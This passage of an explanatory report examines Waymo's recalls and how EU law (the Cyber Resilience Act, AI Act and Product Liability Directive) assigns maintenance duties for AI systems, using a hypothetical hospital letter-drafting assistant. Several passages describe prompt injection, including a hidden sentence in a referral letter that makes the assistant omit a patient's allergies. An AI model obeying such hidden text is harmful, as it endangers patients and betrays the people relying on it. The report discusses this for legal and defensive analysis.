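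The two regulators also set different conditions for restoring service. NHTSA lets Waymo file a recall and restore service once the company has a remedy, and may later examine whether the remedy was adequate, as it is doing in the school bus case. The DMV wants evidence that the correction works before the cars return to freeways. The stricter condition seems reasonable here, since Waymo had updated every affected car by 29 June and similar incidents still occurred in October.

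### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. It compares their crash rate per mile with an estimated rate for human drivers in comparable conditions. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites the company's figures of 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes. Rivers reports a newer Waymo claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

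Waymo has an interest in the result, and the result depends on which human drivers it treats as comparable and how it adjusts for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Still, those choices would have to be badly wrong to explain away 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

This record is less useful for judging a particular defect. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school bus fault, so a count of crashes would not include those violations. The figures also predate the autumn's freeway incidents.

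Comparison with human drivers can still help determine how urgent a defect is. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on that recall, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin in January were not Waymo's. But performing well on average did not exempt Waymo from recalls. In the chains and gates case, it reported nine more collisions with such barriers while discussing comparative risk with NHTSA, and it eventually filed the recall.

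### What one owner can and cannot solve

Single ownership makes it much easier to install a fix. Waymo knows which software each car runs, and it updated the whole fleet in 12 days for the school bus fault and 13 for the construction zones, and imposed the flood restriction in one day. Nobody can leave an old version running through neglect, as people do with Ray, and no customer has to approve or schedule an update. By comparison, more than half of the AI medical device recalls that Lee and colleagues studied were still open when their study ended.

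The same system can also spread a fault to every car. The August 2025 release reached most of the fleet about four weeks after its release date, and the first known school bus violation came after that. The few cars that had the release before then would have met few stopped buses, so the gradual rollout had little chance of revealing the fault. Waymo could keep some cars on the previous version for longer and compare the two groups, but those cars would also wait longer for any fixes in the new version.

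Because Waymo owns the fleet, its engineers have detailed records of each incident, but they still have to work out the cause. The construction zone filing lists two possible causes joined by "and/or", and the remedy had to address both.

Outsiders have little independent evidence that a repair works, because Waymo holds the driving records and runs the tests. When a repair concerns stopping for school buses, they can at least check footage from the cameras that some districts mount on their buses to record vehicles that fail to stop.

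## How European Union law divides maintenance duties

European Union law now partly settles who must maintain an AI system assembled from many organisations' parts. The Cyber Resilience Act makes whoever sells a digital product responsible for keeping it secure. The AI Act adds duties for AI systems that could seriously harm people. The Product Liability Directive governs who compensates a person injured by a defective product.

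Suppose a vendor sells hospitals an assistant that drafts discharge letters from patients' notes. The assistant combines a free open-weight model, an open-source inference server and the vendor's own interface, and the hospital runs it on its own machines. It also contains a small library for reading scanned documents, whose only developer has abandoned it. The three laws start to apply at different times:

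| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of attacks and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: deadline for national laws, which cover products placed on the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: main duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate |

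The two AI Act dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network. Article 3 defines the manufacturer as whoever develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A free product can count too, for example if the company uses it to sell other services. The British law firm Lewis Silkin points out that companies outside the EU must also comply if they sell there.

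In the example, the vendor is the manufacturer of the whole assistant, even though other people wrote most of the code. The Commission published guidance on the act on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats a company that assembles components into a new product under its own name as the manufacturer of the whole product, even if the company bought or adapted the components. National authorities will probably follow the guidance, although it isn't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

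The act does not cover medical devices or cars, which have their own EU rules. An assistant that only drafts letters is probably not a medical device, but it could become one if the vendor added a feature that suggested diagnoses. A different law would then govern the same inference server.

### What the manufacturer has to maintain

Article 13(8) requires the manufacturer to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, including those in other suppliers' components. The period must reflect how long people are expected to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Buyers must be told the month and year support will end at the time of purchase.

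During the support period, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and normally supply the updates free of charge. Unlike CISA's directive, the act does not set deadlines in days. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years.

Annex I requires products to be secure by default and to control who can access them. If Ray counted as a product on the EU market, leaving its login off would be hard to reconcile with that. Manufacturers must also supply security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. LiteLLM did something similar when it added a critical fix to four older versions. Separating the two may not be feasible for a model, because retraining has side effects.

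Security updates should install automatically by default where that suits the product, but users must be able to turn this off or postpone an update. They can therefore still wait a day or more in case a release turns out to be malicious.

The manufacturer must also keep a software bill of materials, but it only has to list the product's top-level dependencies. Direct dependencies made up less than half of the packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted, so a minimal list could leave out most of a product's packages. The act also does not require the list to record copied code or training data. The manufacturer does not have to show the list to customers, so the hospital may still be unable to check whether it runs a vulnerable package.

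Manufacturers may not sell products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities", a rule that is especially hard to apply to language models because every vendor knows that a model may follow instructions hidden in a document. If that weakness alone counted as such a vulnerability, nobody could lawfully sell an assistant that reads outside text.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions", so limits on how a product operates can affect whether a flaw counts as exploitable. If a hospital's AI assistant can't send anything outside the hospital, and a doctor checks every letter against the notes, a manipulated model can do much less damage. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer may have to change a product's design, functions or purpose under the guidance on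 the act if available measures can't adequately reduce a risk. In practice, this favours limiting what a model can access over trying to make it resist every manipulation.

### When a change creates a new product

A substantial modification is a change that affects whether the product meets the act's security requirements, or that alters the purpose it was assessed for. The law treats the modified product as new, so it needs another assessment before it goes on sale.

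Lewis Silkin quotes the guidance as saying that a security update that keeps the system's purpose and adds no new risks is not a substantial change, even if it involves "significant technical changes". The vendor could therefore replace all the model's weights to make it resist hidden instructions without a new assessment. In the United States, the FDA would usually have to approve such a change to a medical device.

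A much smaller change could be substantial, such as the vendor letting the assistant email letters directly to patients. An attacker who manipulated the model could then use it to send out private data. One test in the guidance is whether an update makes new attacks possible, and this one would. Addleshaw Goddard reports that even a security update can be substantial if it adds an interface that outsiders can reach and that the original risk assessment did not foresee.

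Under Article 22, someone other than the manufacturer who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties. Those duties cover only the modified part, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. If a consultancy retrained the assistant for cardiology and sold it to other hospitals, the consultancy could become responsible for the new weights while the vendor remained responsible for the server.

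A hospital that retrained the model only for its own use would not become a manufacturer, because it would not supply the result to anyone. It is unclear under the act whether the vendor would still have to deal with a weakness that the hospital's retraining introduced. The hospital should settle this in its contract with the vendor before changing the model.

A product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the act's main requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had asked for clarification on this point, says that even then only the modified part has to comply.

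Software is placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers that version. Orrick explains that later downloads of the same version are not new placements. A hospital could therefore buy the assistant in 2029 and get no statutory support period, because the vendor first sold that version in November 2027. The hospital should ask when the version was first offered as well as when its support ends.

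### Open-source projects and their stewards

Open-source software counts as a product on the market only if someone supplies it commercially, and a donation link on a project's website does not make the project commercial. An individual who publishes a free inference server has no duties under the act, nor do people who contribute code to a project they don't control.

Article 24 sets lighter duties for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy that covers how developers deal with vulnerabilities, and they must cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited flaws in software they help to develop. The act does not require stewards to provide five years of updates, and authorities cannot fine them for any breach.

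A company can be both a manufacturer and a steward. According to Orrick, under the guidance a company that offers paid and free versions of the same software has only a steward's duties for the free one. This would probably apply to LiteLLM's developer, which sells an enterprise version alongside its free gateway. If the vendor in the example used the free version of such a gateway, it would have to make up for the missing guarantees itself.

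Article 13(6) places most of the work on manufacturers that use open-source components. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains it, fix the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it has written. A company that found a flaw in SGLang would have to fix it in any product it sold with SGLang inside, even if SGLang's maintainers did not respond. But the maintainers would not have to accept the company's fix, so users who downloaded SGLang directly could remain exposed.

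Addleshaw Goddard reports exceptions to the duty to tell maintainers. A manufacturer doesn't have to send a report if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for fixes. The first exception should save volunteers from receiving the same report many times. Under the last, a company that has made its own copy of a project doesn't have to warn the original project about a flaw it finds in the shared code.

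### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. They cover vulnerabilities that attackers have actually exploited and severe incidents affecting a product's security. The manufacturer reports through a single online platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

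| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

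The deadlines start when the manufacturer "becomes aware", which is open to interpretation. According to Thomas Murray, a risk consultancy, the test in the Commission's guidance is a reasonable degree of certainty after a prompt initial assessment. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the act, reports that the platform opened without recording when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Companies therefore need to keep their own evidence of when they became aware, and authorities will find it harder to detect late reports.

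The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 seems to fit the act's definition of a severe incident, which includes anything that puts malicious code into a product or its users' systems. It is less clear whether LiteLLM's developer had to report it, because the attacked package was the free version. The company is probably a steward for that version, and the article that extends reporting to stewards does not apply until December 2027. If the attack also affected the security of the enterprise version, the company would have had to report it as a manufacturer.

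After support for a product ends, its manufacturer no longer has to fix flaws but must still tell the authorities if criminals are attacking it. Users would at least learn that they should stop using the product.

Component flaws create a similar gap. Addleshaw Goddard says a vendor doesn't have to report a flaw in an inference server to the authorities if attackers have exploited it at other companies but not in the vendor's assistant. The vendor must still deal with the flaw once the remaining duties apply.

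Reports may describe flaws that have no fix yet, so the reporting platform is an attractive target for attackers. Article 16 lets a national team delay passing on a report for security reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA initially receives only general information. ENISA must also restrict details of unfixed flaws to people who need them. These safeguards reduce the risk, but manufacturers still have to trust the authorities to keep the information secure.

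### The AI Act

The AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Most of the AI Act's maintenance duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be high-risk, but an assistant that drafts discharge letters probably would not. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, including against poisoned training data and inputs designed to trick the model. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform once in use. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious problems.

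This monitoring duty comes closer than the Cyber Resilience Act to covering a model's gradual decline. If a change in the hospital's patients made an emergency ranking less accurate, the provider's monitoring should detect the decline, even though there would be no attacker or vulnerability.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that used its letter-drafting assistant to rank emergency patients would take on the provider's duties. The vendor would then have to give the hospital the necessary information and technical help, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out turning the assistant into a high-risk system.

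The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks. Changes that the provider planned in advance and that the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications.

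Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to give documentation to companies that build on their models. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from much of this duty unless their models are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the thousands of people who adapt open-weight models will rarely reach that threshold.

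None of these duties sets a minimum support period for a model, so a developer can document an open-weight model properly, release it and never publish another version.

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap when a product is also a high-risk AI system. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a product that meets that act's security requirements as also meeting the AI Act's security requirements, provided the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the required level of protection. The manufacturer can prepare one set of technical documents and one declaration for both laws. The AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness apply separately. But when a model misreads an unusual document, it is unclear whether the problem is one of security or robustness, because the same error can occur by accident or through an attack.

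### The Product Liability Directive

The first two laws require companies to act before anyone is hurt, while the Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive entered into force in December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for putting it into national law.

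Under the directive, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, used through the cloud or sold as a service, and the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer (text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*).

A manufacturer can often avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if it had control over the software update, or the missing update, that caused the defect. Under European Union law, control includes the ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for sending a harmful update or for failing to send a necessary one.

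Suppose an attacker uses a known flaw in the inference server to remove a drug allergy from a discharge letter, and the patient becomes ill after being given the drug. The patient would have a strong claim against the vendor if it had left the flaw unfixed for six months. If the vendor had sent a fix that the hospital did not install, the vendor would have a much better defence, and the patient might have to bring a different claim against the hospital.

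Only individuals can claim under the directive. The hospital could not use it to recover the cost of a week without its assistant, and FutureSearch could not use it to recover lost revenue. Businesses still have to rely on their contracts for such losses.

### Three faults in the hospital's assistant

Suppose the vendor first sells the assistant in January 2028, when the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, and three faults appear over the next two years.

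The first is a flaw in the inference server that lets anyone on the hospital's network run commands. The vendor must fix it, send the hospital an update, report the flaw to the server's maintainers and share its patch with them. If attackers have exploited the flaw in the assistant, the vendor must also send an early warning within 24 hours. The act does not require the hospital to install the update, though other EU law requires larger healthcare organisations to manage the security of their systems.

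The second fault is in the model's weights. A sentence hidden in a referral letter makes the assistant leave out a patient's allergies. The vendor must address this fault because the act defines a vulnerability as any weakness in the product that a cyber threat can exploit. The vendor could block the hidden text, have ordinary software copy allergies directly from the patient's record, or withdraw the feature.

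The duties of the model's developer are less certain. The act defines software as computer code, which the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explained generally means machine code or source code. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so a file containing only weights may not be software. Even if it is, a developer that gives the model away without making money from it has not placed it on the market. The vendor can ask the developer for a better model but probably can't require one.

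The third fault is in the abandoned library, which crashes and exposes data when it reads a certain scanned page. The vendor has nobody to report the fault to, but it must still repair or replace the library for as long as it supports the assistant. The law therefore gives the vendor a reason to check whether anyone still maintains the product's parts before selling it. The act's introduction suggests looking at a component's history of security updates, which would have revealed that the library was no longer maintained.

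These duties do little to protect customers if the vendor goes out of business. The vendor must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it closes, but nobody has to take over the repairs. The hospital could try to maintain the open-source parts itself, but it would need a contract that gave it the interface's source code to maintain the rest.

### Hosted services and systems without a seller

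The Cyber Resilience Act depends heavily on how people receive software. The guidance says that software which runs remotely, and which users only access, is not by itself a product under the act. A remote service comes within the act if it supports a product's functions and the manufacturer designed it or had it designed. The same assistant can therefore fall under different rules:

| How the hospital gets the assistant | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
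|---|---|---|
| Buys it and runs it on its own machines | Covers the assistant | Vendor can be liable |
| Uses the vendor's service through a web browser | Generally does not apply | Vendor can be liable |
| Installs an app that needs the vendor's own servers | Covers the app and the service behind it | Vendor can be liable |
| Installs an app that uses another company's hosted model | Covers the app; the vendor must check the outside service | Vendor can be liable, and perhaps the model's host |
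| Builds it from free parts for its own use | No manufacturer to hold responsible | Hospital can count as the manufacturer |

The EU's NIS2 directive covers hosted services by requiring medium-sized and large cloud companies to manage risks to their networks and systems. It protects the service as a whole but does not give each customer a support period or a right to keep a particular model. OpenAI's customers could not have used the Cyber Resilience Act to keep GPT-4o either.

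A vendor in the fourth row may owe its customers five years of security support while the company hosting the model can shut the model down at a few months' notice. The act lets the vendor consider the support periods of important components when it sets its own, but this does not lower the five-year minimum. The vendor needs a second model it can switch to, or a hosting contract that covers the full support period.

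In the last row, the hospital could have to compensate an injured patient even though the Cyber Resilience Act requires nobody to repair the system. The hospital saves the vendor's fee but takes over the vendor's work, including watching for flaws in every part.

Free models on public hubs also fall largely outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Its introduction says that hosting software on an open repository does not in itself count as supplying it commercially, so a site such as Hugging Face doesn't usually become a distributor by storing a model. The act would not have helped much with Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the model's defect was in what it had learned, and people could exploit that defect without attacking a system.

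### Voluntary codes in Britain and Australia

The British government's 2025 *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* covers some of the same duties but carries no legal penalties. It assigns tasks by what each organisation does, whether or not anyone sells a product. Under the code, developers should provide security updates where possible and notify the organisations that operate the system, which should pass the updates on to users. Developers should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again.

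The code deals more directly with models than the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does. Under the code, developers should help operators prepare for model changes, for example by offering early access and separate versions, which would benefit a hospital using a hosted assistant. However, the code is voluntary, while manufacturers that don't comply with the Act risk a large fine.

Australia's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) is also voluntary and lets organisations decide more of how to divide maintenance duties. It recommends that they first decide who is accountable, and that they share essential information about their systems. This suits arrangements that fit the EU's categories poorly, such as a hospital that retrains a vendor's model. It is less useful when a supplier is much larger than its customer and refuses to accept a task.

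Both documents can still shape contracts. The hospital in the example could write the British division of tasks into its contract with the vendor, which would make it binding on both.

### Objections to the EU's approach

Open-source developers feared that the Cyber Resilience Act would burden volunteers with the duties of a software company. The final text addresses much of this concern by exempting individuals who give their software away and sparing stewards from fines. Manufacturers must also share their fixes, which could give maintainers new help. However, volunteers will probably receive more vulnerability reports, and many projects already struggle to check the ones they get.

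It is still unclear whether an organisation that helps a project only occasionally counts as a steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to confirm that incidental support doesn't make an organisation a steward, but the final guidance did not. A company might stop lending servers or staff to a project because of this uncertainty. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that a working group founded by the Eclipse Foundation, with members including Microsoft, Siemens and Red Hat, has published a paper on open questions about the steward role.

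Companies also object that the laws overlap. One attack on the hospital's assistant could require reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and the EU's data protection law, each with its own recipients. The guidance aligns the meaning of "becoming aware" across these laws, so the reporting periods should start at the same time. The guidance does not explain in detail how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act work together, but the Commission has said further guidance may.

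Small companies may find it hardest to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. cyberresilienceact.eu reports that ENISA worked with them in summer 2026 and found that their awareness of the act was ahead of their practical ability to follow it. The same guide notes that by late July the EU had not officially listed any technical standard for the act. A manufacturer that follows a listed standard can presume that it complies. Without one, a small vendor has to show for itself that its product is secure enough.

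Article 13(10) eases the apparent mismatch between a five-year support period and language models, which developers often replace within months. Once a manufacturer has released a substantially modified version, it can stop fixing earlier ones if their users can move to the latest version without paying for it or for changes to their hardware or software environment. On these terms, the vendor can replace the assistant's model every year without maintaining five old models.

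The exception depends on what counts as an extra cost. Lewis Silkin quotes the guidance as including "mandatory purchases of new hardware", so the vendor could not abandon the old version if the new model needed larger graphics chips than the hospital had. It is less clear whether testing counts. The hospital would have to check that the new model still drafted letters correctly, which could take its staff weeks. But the guidance excludes burdens that people normally expect with a software update, and a vendor could argue that testing is one of them.
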